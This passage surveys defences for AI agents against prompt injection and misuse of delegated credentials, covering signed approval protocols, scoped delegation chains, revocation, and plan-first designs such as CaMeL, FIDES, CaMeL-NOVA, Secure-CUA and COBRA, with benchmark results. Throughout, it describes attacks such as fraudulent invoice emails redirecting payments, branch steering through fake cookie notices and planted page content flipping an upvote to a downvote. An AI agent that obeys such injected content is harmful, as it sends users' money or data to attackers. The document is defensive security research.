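In their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), a separate program, the custodian, stores the secret in encrypted form. The agent sends the custodian an exact description *o* of the operation it wants, such as a payment of $480 to the supplier's saved account. The custodian generates a random value *r* that will work only once and sends both to the user's device. The device displays the operation, and if the user approves, a security key or similar hardware signs

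*β* = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)),

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values together, and the label stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. The user's device also sends the custodian a key for decrypting the stored secret. Before acting, the custodian computes *β* again from the description in front of it and checks the signature. It then performs the operation with the secret and returns only the result to the agent.

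If the agent changes the payee after the user has approved, H(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. If it submits the same approval twice, the custodian detects that *r* has already been used. An agent fully controlled by an attacker can still propose operations but cannot carry them out.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP satisfies six under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, keeping the secret safe from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. They also rated ten other arrangements using public documentation. Secret stores and credential proxies mostly kept reusable authority away from the agent but did not tie each use to an operation the user had signed. Delegation schemes, including the one from South and colleagues, did better on authorisation but left a reusable token with the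 agent. SUDP was built to meet these properties, so its good score is expected, but the difference between the other two groups looks real.

The protocol adds less than a millisecond per call, which cannot include the time a person takes to read and approve a request. To reduce interruptions, a user can sign a grant that allows several or unlimited uses before it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. Such a grant restores some of the convenience of an ordinary token, but also some of its security risk.

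SUDP also requires that the custodian can perform the operation. This is simple when the bank offers a function for making payments. If the agent has to click through the bank's website in a logged-in browser, the session again gives the agent reusable authority, and the custodian protects only the password.

### Receipts for what the user agreed to

Both the agent and its operator, the company that builds and runs it, can depart from the user's terms. The operator might, for instance, rewrite the agent's instructions after the user has agreed to them. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a signed receipt to make such changes detectable.

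The receipt lists allowed and denied actions, prohibitions that the operator may not override, a time window, and a hash of the operator's instructions. The user signs it and submits it to a public log. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can insert or delete an entry without detection. The agent may start only after the log confirms that it has recorded the receipt. If the operator later changes a word of the instructions, the hash no longer matches. Before signing, the user can see a draft of the scope. The software derives this draft by running the agent in a sandbox and recording what it tries to access.

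Nelson claims the log makes any deviation by the operator provable without further trust. That seems too strong, because a checker needs the instructions actually in use to recompute the hash, and the operator holds those. An optional field ties the receipt to a measurement from secure hardware, which would help where such hardware exists. A matching hash would still not show that the agent had obeyed the instructions.

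The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and has no official standing. It has a single author, whose Authproof project also hosts an implementation. It is intended as an informational document, not a standard, and the May 2026 version expired on 22 November 2026.

### Authority along a chain of agents

An agent often splits a task among helper agents, which may delegate parts of it further. OAuth's Token Exchange extension can list every party in this delegation chain. The list helps auditors, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that the record must also state what each step authorised and on what conditions, in a form a person can interpret. The record should also limit what the next agent is allowed to do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, requires services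 to validate the entire chain and ensure that no agent passes on more permission than it holds. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that services can verify cryptographically.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, works out the rule in detail. A scope consists of permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When a parent with scope 1 delegates to a helper whose role has scope 2, software outside the model gives the helper

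(*R₁* ∩ *R₂*, *A₁* ∩ *A₂*, *D₁* ∩ *D₂*, *X₁* ∪ *X₂*).

A helper can never have more permissions or fewer prohibitions than its parent. It also inherits its parent's budget, including the part already used. The budget limits quantities such as the number of irreversible actions and the total damage that the resources within reach could cause. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one link in the delegation chain to the next, so an attacker who takes over a helper gains at most what that helper could reach.

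In the invoice task, the main agent could give one helper the mailbox and another the payment function. If the fraudulent message takes over the mail helper, that helper cannot pay anyone, but it can report the false account number to the main agent, which can make payments. Narrowing a helper's authority limits only its own actions, so the payee restriction is still needed to limit what other agents do on its advice.

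The forbidden combinations address a different danger. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether the model could be tricked. On AgentDojo, the defence cut the success rate of data or money theft from 75–100%, depending on the kind of task, to zero. It also cut the rate for destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

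The protection depends heavily on the list of combinations. In another benchmark, InjecAgent, deleting one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the full list, harmful actions that needed only one step succeeded 60.4% of the time, because the system does not examine each action's details. This matters for the invoice task, where the agent must read mail and then make a payment. The user's stated purpose would have to lift any ban on that pair, and the system might then treat the supplier and the fraudster alike unless someone had defined each payee as a separate resource.

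AgentDojo's tasks involve a single agent, so these results provide little evidence about delegation. To test delegation chains, Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight links, and the software gave the expected answer in all of them. This is a sensible check of the code, but it isn't evidence about how chains behave in use.

The proof also covers one chain at a time, but an agent can delegate to two helpers at once. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that gives two helpers permission to buy one each. Neither helper exceeds its limit, but the user ends up with two items. Two copies of the Macaroon for the supplier's invoice would likewise allow a double payment if the bank kept no record of use. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which a helper reserves the purchase before making it. The check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible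 step. If the request then times out, the reservation has to stay in place until someone confirms whether the purchase went through.

### Revoking one link and containing one branch

A short expiry time is the simplest way to limit what users have to undo when they change their minds. Withdrawing a single delegation before it expires is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose an invoice agent and a payroll agent both delegate to the same payment helper, and the user withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the helper. If the software revokes the helper and everything below it, payroll stops too. If the software revokes that delegation only within one company's systems, a helper further down the chain at another company may keep authority it should have lost.

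Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result with a graph *G* whose arrows are delegations. Write reach(*G*) for the agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing delegation *e* should remove authority from

*T(e, G)* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, from exactly those agents whose every chain ran through *e*. The payment helper keeps its authority because the payroll agent's link survives. If the user withdraws both links together, the software has to remove both from the graph before calculating. Calculated separately, each withdrawal appears to leave the helper with another source of authority, so it would keep its access after losing both. In tests on random graphs, adding up separate answers in this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

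Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and 13 of them contained an agent with more than one delegator. Among 1,960 withdrawals, they examined 320 in which a shared agent still had another valid source of authority. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link wrongly disabled the shared agent in all 320. In all 880 cases where a withdrawal's effects crossed into another organisation, revoking only within one organisation left some agent with authority it should have lost. VERA was right every time, but the correct answers were defined by its own formula. The failures of the simpler rules are more informative, though Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves.

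The formula assumes that any one surviving chain is enough to authorise an agent. A company that requires two managers to approve a payment would need a different formula. VERA also assumes that organisations sign honest records, and it leaves open how quickly news of a revocation arrives. Even prompt revocation cannot recall information that an agent has already sent.

An agent in a delegation chain may appear compromised even though nobody has revoked its authority. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent has received, *D*, from the authority it may use at the moment, *E(t)*, and requires that *E(t)* ⊆ *D* at all times. A security alert can shrink *E(t)* without cancelling any credential. If an agent near the top of a chain looks compromised, the policy might let the agents below it keep reading files but not write to them. An alert lower down can put that branch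 into a "jail" mode with very few permissions, while unrelated branches continue as normal. If a required status report is missing or out of date, the software refuses the action.

Khan and Syed present worked examples and proofs that follow from their definitions, but they report no implementation or experiment. Their design also depends on another system to raise the alert. A detector could easily miss the message with new bank details because it reads like ordinary business correspondence, and the branch would then keep its full authority.

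### Valid signatures on bad terms

Suppose a model drafts the invoice contract and writes "any payee" where the user meant the supplier. The user skims it and signs. The bank verifies the token, the receipt is logged, every helper stays within its scope, and the agent still pays the fraudster $480. The cryptographic checks all pass because a signature proves who granted which scope, not whether that scope matched what the user wanted. The signature may even leave the user worse off in a dispute, since the bank now has evidence that the user authorised payments to anyone.

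A user who signs the right terms can still lose money. For example, an agent might find an old $450 invoice in the mailbox and pay it, although the user settled it by cheque last month. The second payment would comply with the terms because it sends a permitted amount to the permitted account before the deadline. Muruaga explicitly places such errors outside the design's scope, since the design limits an agent's authority but does not check whether an authorised action is correct.

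## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

A delegation contract limits what an agent may do, but within those limits the agent still chooses its actions after reading untrusted content. Deciding on the actions first would prevent that content from adding new ones. DRIFT makes a plan first, but its agent can still propose departures from it after reading untrusted content. A stricter design never shows untrusted content to the model that plans.

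### Two models and an interpreter

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider might have written, but it has no tools, and Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

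Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and displays it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model directs these steps without reading the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, which is that the privileged model may see output that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

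Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use than an ordinary assistant, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there while following its plan exactly.

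CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built in response, labels the data. The planner, the privileged model, turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records which values came from which others. Each value's label gives its source and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, but they are not the access tokens Hardy meant by the word. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that inspects the labels. If the quarantined model took Bob's address from the notes, the address is untrusted, and the policy can block sending the document or require the user's approval first.

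This design provides control-flow integrity: the agent performs only the actions in a plan fixed from trusted input. An injected instruction can change a value but cannot add a step to the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an injection could not alter an email's subject or body because the planner had already written them, but the recipient's address came from an untrusted email and kept its untrusted label. The protection also works when one agent passes a poisoned database entry to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that each agent receives the entry as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted both times.

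Machine-checked proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirm that an injection cannot add a tool call to a two-model agent. They also show that without the labels, the quarantined model could copy private notes into a reply that the plan was already going to send. Labels that follow only the data can still miss a leak, because when a plan branches on a private value, the branch it takes may reveal that value. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this, but the proofs do not cover that mode.

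Debenedetti and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved even with CaMeL, partly because users have to write and maintain its policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to finish writing the program before any tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner choose one action at a time. After each tool call, software checks the label on the result. If the result is trusted, the planner receives it and can use it to choose the next action. If it is untrusted, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

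The labels combine by a simple rule. Write **T** for trusted and **U** for untrusted. If a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

*label(z)* = *label(x)* ⊔ *label(y)*, where **T** ⊔ **U** = **U**.

A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data, and a combined value may go only to people allowed to read every part of it. FIDES can then require that the planner decided to send a message and chose its recipient without having seen untrusted text, while still allowing the message to quote a web page.

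Sometimes the planner cannot continue without knowing what a variable contains. Opening the variable makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions. The planner can instead ask a quarantined model a question whose answer must have a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner act on it, although an attacker can still cause the wrong answer.

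Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague takes the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain, but completing today's items on a to-do list requires reading the list before choosing the actions. The two-model design suits the first kind of task. For the second, somebody has to trust the list or approve the resulting actions.

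With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under policy enforcement, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Without enforcement, hiding data behind variables reduced task completion by 6.3%.

Deterministic defences like CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected agent receives no approvals, while the unprotected agent would need many to be safe. They therefore counted the tasks each agent finished without any action that needed a person's approval. Using o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the basic agent finished 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Their own version, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1% by giving the planner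 the policies that applied, so that it could avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

### A plan for a screen the planner has never seen

CaMeL and FIDES were built for named tools, such as `send_email`, whose arguments have fixed meanings. A planner can write calls to these tools without seeing the screen. To plan a click, however, it needs to know the button's coordinates, whether the browser is open and whether a cookie banner is covering the button. A screenshot would supply this information, but it may also contain untrusted text.

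Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that this obstacle is smaller than it looks, because only a few situations at each step are likely enough to prepare for, even though the number of possible screens is practically unlimited. For example, the page may have loaded, a banner may be in the way, or the agent may have ended up on the wrong site. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a program with branches for such situations before the agent takes its first screenshot.

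Each part of the program has three steps: observe, verify and act. In the first, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, or software extracts text from the page's structure. In the second, a separate isolated call compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter uses the result to pick a branch. In the third, the vision model returns the coordinates of a control that the planner described in words, and the interpreter clicks there. The planner never receives any of these results.

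A much shortened plan for the invoice task might look like this:

```
# written before the first screenshot
open_page(MAILBOX)
click(find("the newest invoice email from the supplier"))
seen = observe("Which email is open?")
if not verify(seen, "an invoice from the supplier is open"):
    stop("no invoice found")
amount = read_number("the total due on this invoice")
if amount > 500:
    stop("over the limit")

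open_page(BANK)
seen = observe("What is on the screen?")
if verify(seen, "a cookie banner covers the page"):
    click(find("the button that closes the banner"))
click(find("the supplier in the list of saved payees"))
seen = observe("Which payee is selected?")
if not verify(seen, "the supplier's saved account is selected"):
    stop("wrong payee")
type_into(find("the amount box"), amount)
click(find("the button that sends the payment"))
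save_receipt(RECEIPTS)
```

The message with new bank details has no obvious way to affect this plan, because no line takes an account number from an email. If the list of payees changes order just before the click, the check on the selected payee should stop the payment. Like the invoice contract, the plan fails if the supplier has moved to an invoicing service, a change that an ordinary agent would probably have handled.

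Real plans are much longer. Foerster and colleagues compared theirs with the plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo.

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt. These fallback branches matter for security because each gives someone who controls part of the screen another decision to influence.

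The planner needed extensive guidance to write such plans. Foerster and colleagues added general routines to its standing instructions, including how to dismiss cookie banners and what to do when a click has no effect. One test task began on drugs.com and asked the agent to browse "the natural products database", which was linked from an inner page under a heading for browsing drugs by category. Without firm instructions to explore the open site first, the planner tended to leave it and search for another natural products database it had encountered in training. The full method completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 when both the guidance and the verification step were removed.

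### What planning blind costs

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures depend on pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

The 57% figure is based on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection when limited to 15 steps. The protected agent had up to five attempts at each. Two smaller open models, OpenCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were tested the same way.

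| Model reading the screen | Tasks it had solved unprotected | Solved by CaMeL-NOVA on first attempt | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |

On its first attempt, the protected Claude agent therefore solved well under a third of the tasks. The task selection somewhat favours the unprotected agents, since they would probably fail a few of their own tasks on a second run. But achieving the pass@5 rate in practice requires a way to pick the successful plan out of five, which Foerster and colleagues did not build. Repeated attempts are harmless in a test that resets the computer each time, but without that reset, an agent that tried five plans in turn on the invoice task might pay the bill twice before anyone noticed that the first attempt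 had worked.

The 19% gain is relative: UI-TARS scored 29.0% under CaMeL-NOVA with three attempts at each task, and 24.4% alone with one attempt. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. On the 339 tasks that the benchmark could check, the protected agent solved 51 on its first attempt and the unprotected model solved 60. Isolation therefore made the small model slightly worse on a single attempt, even though a much larger model did the protected agent's planning.

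Better planners should narrow the gap. When each of the three models read the screen for the same 60 tasks, their five-attempt scores were within 3.3 percentage points of one another, so the planner must have mattered more than the model reading the screen. Nine models, all now old, were tried as planners on 17 tasks. GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved ten and the other seven solved between four and six each.

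Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to screens by letting its planner see yes-or-no answers about them. It performed about as well as CaMeL-NOVA on the same 60 tasks, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA. FIDES used so many because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

### What control-flow integrity leaves open

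Control-flow integrity rules out attacks that add actions to the plan. If the plan contains no step that emails a file, no text or image on any screen can make the agent email one. This guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly, but it doesn't depend on recognising the attack or on how well the quarantined model resists it. A person or a program can also inspect a complete plan before any of it runs.

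However, a plan made from trusted input may still be bad. If the plan had taken the supplier's account number from the latest invoice, the fraudulent message would have succeeded without breaking control-flow integrity. A planner could make this mistake, especially if the request said only "pay this bill".

Control-flow integrity also doesn't prevent untrusted content from choosing a branch or filling in a critical value, which would require data-flow integrity. Foerster and colleagues found that a deceptive page can lead the agent down a branch the planner never meant for that situation, which they call branch steering. The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan contains. An attacker can send the agent to a hostile website with one deception if the plan includes a routine step such as closing a cookie banner. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already makes a payment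 and at least two consistent deceptions, for example about the recipient and the confirmation button. The invoice plan makes a payment, so it would be among the more attractive targets.

The labels in CaMeL would normally limit such damage, but Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies. A policy can check the recipient passed to `send_email`, but a click's coordinates contain nothing comparable to check.

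*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu et al., 2026) demonstrated the problem on CaMeL-NOVA, which it calls CaMeL-CUA. The task was to upvote a particular forum post. In four of five runs, content planted on the page caused the agent to downvote someone else's post instead. The attack did not need branch steering. The interpreter followed the intended branch and executed the intended line, but that line clicked on whatever coordinates the vision model returned.

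### Hiding only the untrusted parts of the screen

A page usually mixes the site's own buttons and labels with text from strangers, and the planner needs to see the buttons much more than the text. Kolluri and colleagues tested separating the two on WASP, a set of attacks on browser agents using copies of GitLab and Reddit. Their agent read a text outline of each page in which software had replaced posts and issue descriptions with variables. No attack diverted it from its task, while between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted a basic agent, depending on the model and the site. It also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But the test included only two kinds of task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither required the agent to read the replaced text.

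Secure-CUA, which Choudhary and colleagues at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison presented in October 2026, applies this separation to screenshots and to tasks that do need the hidden text. It distinguishes untrusted content that changes what the agent decides to do from content that changes where the agent clicks after a sound decision. Planning without seeing the content gives the decision some protection, but the downvotes showed that it does not protect the click.

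At every step, a browser extension covers the untrusted regions of the page with numbered blocks. Each block shows the type of element it hides and the approximate length of the text. A planning model receives this masked page and writes a short program that must end in exactly one action. The program may ask questions about a numbered region, but it must fix the wording and answer type of each question before asking any of them. A quarantined model then views that region and answers.

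The type of answer determines how the program can use it. The program can use numbers and yes-or-no answers in calculations and to choose between branches it already contains. Free text stays hidden from the planner. The program may compare it with a fixed phrase, type it into a field or return it to the user, but cannot use it to name the control to click.

Choudhary and colleagues describe a shopkeeper who wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The program fixes the action as typing into the description field, and the review supplies only the text. If the review contains an instruction to change the title instead, the agent types that sentence into the description with the rest. A separate model finds the field on the masked page, so nothing in the review or a nearby advert can affect the coordinates. Just before acting, the software checks that the page still matches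 the one the program was written for, which guards against the stale screenshots that Jiang and colleagues exploited.

The planner writes a new program after each action, so it can adapt to what the site displays. This accounts for most of the difference in utility. On 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, the average success rates across three recent models were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
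|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | about 140 s |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 s |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 408 s |

Individual results varied around the average. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA outperformed the unprotected agent on all four sites, while its largest loss was 13.4 percentage points, with Claude Opus 5 on one site. The comparison with CaMeL-CUA is probably too harsh on CaMeL-CUA, because Choudhary and colleagues used GPT-5 to write all of its plans but gave Secure-CUA newer models to plan with, and Foerster and colleagues found that model quality matters most in planning. Still, CaMeL-CUA's 13.17% is close to the 15.0% of checkable OSWorld tasks that CaMeL-NOVA solved on its first attempt with UI-TARS, so a large gap would probably remain with a better planner.

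Choudhary and colleagues argue for Secure-CUA's security with a proof and ran no attacks on it. They show that if every decision and every click meets their two requirements, so does any sequence of them, even against an attacker who adapts. The proof assumes that the software works correctly, the model locating controls is accurate, and the masks cover everything an attacker could have written. These assumptions are reasonable for a proof, but an attack test would have shown how often they hold.

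The proof also doesn't rule out anything the program allows. In the invoice task, a program on the mail page could read the total as a number and store it, and a later program could type it into the bank's payment form. An attacker who forged the invoice could then affect the amount, up to the $500 limit, but not the payee. If the planner instead wrote a program that copied the account number from the email into the form, Secure-CUA would carry it out. Its tests don't cover this case, because every task stayed on a single website.

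The masks depend on rules written by hand for each site. A discussion forum needed 18 rules, while a shop's administration pages needed 123 because customers had supplied so many of the names, addresses and search terms on display. A bank's page would need rules that distinguish the names of saved payees, which the user typed, from the name on a payment request displayed beside them, which the sender chose. A rule that trusted both would let a stranger put the supplier's name on the planner's screen.

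## Limiting what untrusted content can choose within a plan

In a branch steering attack, false information on a page leads the agent to take a harmful branch that its plan allows. For example, Foerster and colleagues planted a false cookie notice, and the plan allowed every click that took the agent to the attacker's website.

Masking the page leaves a similar weakness, which Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in a design much like Secure-CUA in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. An attacker can make the agent act on the wrong repository or issue by causing a false "yes" about one item in a list. The paper suggests asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

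Agents that call named tools have the same problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, built 144 cases in which planted content tries to change a value, such as a recipient, in a call the agent was going to make anyway. In one illustration, a transfer goes to an account the attacker supplied although the protected payee record never changed, which is almost exactly the fraud in the invoice task. The attacks succeeded 93.06% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL with its policies switched on cut this to 0.69%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.28% to 43.75%.

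### What data-flow integrity asks for

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) treats branch steering as a failure of data-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data neither influence the choice of branch nor set critical values.

Taken literally, the condition on branches would rule out most useful plans. For example, an agent has to act on whether a cookie banner covers the page, even though that information is untrusted. A practical defence therefore has to let untrusted content determine some of the agent's choices and limit the harm those choices can do.

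The same applies to values. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes setting trust separately for each argument, so that an email can quote a web page without the page determining the recipient, as in FIDES. Knowing which document a value came from is not always enough. In a test reported in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), trusted documents contained blocks of outside text, and checks based only on the source let all 40 attacks through. A genuine email from the supplier that quotes someone else's message would pose the same problem.

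### Asking another model to check

One safeguard is to have another model check the first one's answers. Foerster and colleagues tried two versions. One compared the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, and it caught false cookie notices in six of ten runs. The other added a model from a different company to examine the screenshot alongside the first model's answer, and it caught them in five of ten. Each version also raised a false alarm on three of eight ordinary browser tasks, usually because it mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake. A separate attack using a doctored advert got past even the strictest setting.

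The samples are tiny, but the problem is general because the checking model also reads content that the attacker may have written. Content that works on one model often fails on another, so the extra check lowers the risk, but some content could still work on both. The fuller check also raised CaMeL-NOVA's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

Foerster and colleagues concluded that any data-flow defence for computer-use agents would be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. COBRA, which several of the same researchers presented in October 2026, avoids this problem by checking the web request that the click produces.

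### How COBRA limits each branch

COBRA starts from the user's request and descriptions of what sites and tools can do. A site's description, called an agent sitemap, lists each operation with the web request that performs it, such as `POST /loans/{id}/approve`, and the named fields the request carries. MCP tools already come with a list of names and arguments. The user must approve every description before COBRA relies on it, and COBRA stores a hash of the approved version. If anyone later changes even a sentence of explanation, the hash no longer matches and COBRA requires a new approval.

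The planner uses this material to write a branching program before the agent reads any untrusted content. At this stage, COBRA asks the user for any critical value that the task needs if the user hasn't given it and the plan has no authorised source for it. Ordinary code then parses the program and lists its branches. The planner attaches constraints to each branch, limiting which sites and tools it may contact and which values its requests may contain.

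While the program runs, a quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen. Each answer must have the type the plan declared, such as a price or a date, and the model can also report that the information isn't visible. Ordinary code uses the answer to select a branch. A component called the Branch Resolution Hub then puts the observed values into that branch's constraints and combines them with the constraints of the branches around it. If *A(b)* is the set of operations that the constraints on branch *b* allow, then inside nested branches *b₁* to *b_k* the agent may perform only those in

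*A(b₁)* ∩ *A(b₂)* ∩ … ∩ *A(b_k)*.

When the program leaves a branch, the permissions for that branch end.

Two proxies, programs between the agent and the outside services, make the final check. One inspects web requests, including those produced by clicks, and the other inspects MCP calls. They apply fixed rules and refuse any request with a value that is missing or has the wrong type. Even if the vision model has been deceived about a button, the resulting request still has to fit the constraints.

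For the invoice task, suppose the bank has published a description of its payment operation and the user has approved it. The relevant part of the plan might look like this:

```
# from the bank's approved description
operation: POST /payments    fields: payee_id, amount

# the plan and its constraints
PAYEE  = supplier's saved payee_id     # fixed before the run
amount = read_number("the total due on this invoice")

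if amount > 500:
    stop("over the limit")     # may send: no payment
else:
    pay_supplier(amount)       # may send: POST /payments
                               #   where payee_id = PAYEE
                               #   and amount = the number read
```

If the agent selects the wrong payee because the list changed order or a deceptive element on the page misled the vision model, the request carries the wrong `payee_id` and the proxy rejects it. If the amount due rises from $480 to $840 after the agent has read it, the amount in the request no longer matches the amount the agent read, so the proxy rejects that request too.

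The amount is less protected than the payee because, as with Secure-CUA, a forged invoice could still set it to any value up to the $500 limit. `PAYEE` has to come from the user or from a source the plan authorises, such as the bank's own record of saved payees, so the fraud would still succeed if that source were chosen carelessly.

### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues also built a benchmark for these attacks, STEER-Bench. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to drug doses. Testing some tasks in several configurations gave 199 attack cases and 138 ordinary ones. Agents without COBRA's features could run only 74 of the attack cases. On these, attacks succeeded in 94.4% of attempts against a standard agent and 89.5% against the plain two-model design. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA. It kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance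 on ordinary tasks and blocked a legitimate action in four of the 138 cases.

To find out which parts of COBRA mattered, they removed one protection at a time and reran the attacks aimed at it.

| Protection removed | Attack cases | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the values in web requests | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on MCP calls | 15 | 67% |
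| One set of limits for web requests and MCP calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rules on where critical values may come from | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from untrusted content | 9 | 67% |
| Expiry of permissions when a branch ends | 10 | 100% |
| Limits carried through nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Overall, 87.6% of attacks succeeded when the relevant protection was removed. Where the figure is below 100%, another check caught some of the attacks. The ablations are good evidence that each protection stops attacks the others don't.

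The 0% is weaker evidence about attacks in general. The benchmark and the defence have the same authors, and each group of attacks targets a component that COBRA includes by design. An attack counts as successful when the harmful action violates the constraints in force at that point, and the proxies are designed to refuse such actions. The attacker also can't inspect the committed plan or adapt to it. Foerster and colleagues had earlier assumed that an attacker could roughly predict a plan, which seems realistic for common tasks.

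A two-model design is supposed to prevent attacks from introducing actions outside the plan, yet in the nine cases that tested this, 89% of attacks succeeded against the two-model agent. The most likely explanation is that a planned click can produce an unplanned request, as it did when Choudhary and colleagues turned an upvote into a downvote.

### Tests on other teams' benchmarks

COBRA and the plain two-model agent both blocked all 51 injections in OS-Harm, a set of attacks on desktop agents, so separating planning from the screen was enough to stop these attacks. To test the web proxy by itself, Zingrillo and colleagues took the 21 cases that attempt an unauthorised web request and ran them on an agent told to obey any instructions on the screen. All 21 requests went through without the proxy and none with it.

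COBRA's results on WASP show how much it relies on site descriptions. Without them, the proxy can only compare a request's destination with a list of permitted sites. Of the 19 attacks at the request level, it blocked the five that contacted another site, and the other 14 succeeded. In one of those 14, the user asks for a comment on a GitLab issue and the injected action adds an access key to a repository. Both requests go to the same GitLab server. With descriptions of GitLab's and Reddit's operations, the proxy could tell such requests apart, and all 19 attacks failed. In the invoice task, if the bank has published no description, COBRA cannot enforce the payee or the amount on the bank's website, because any payment the user could make would go to a permitted site.

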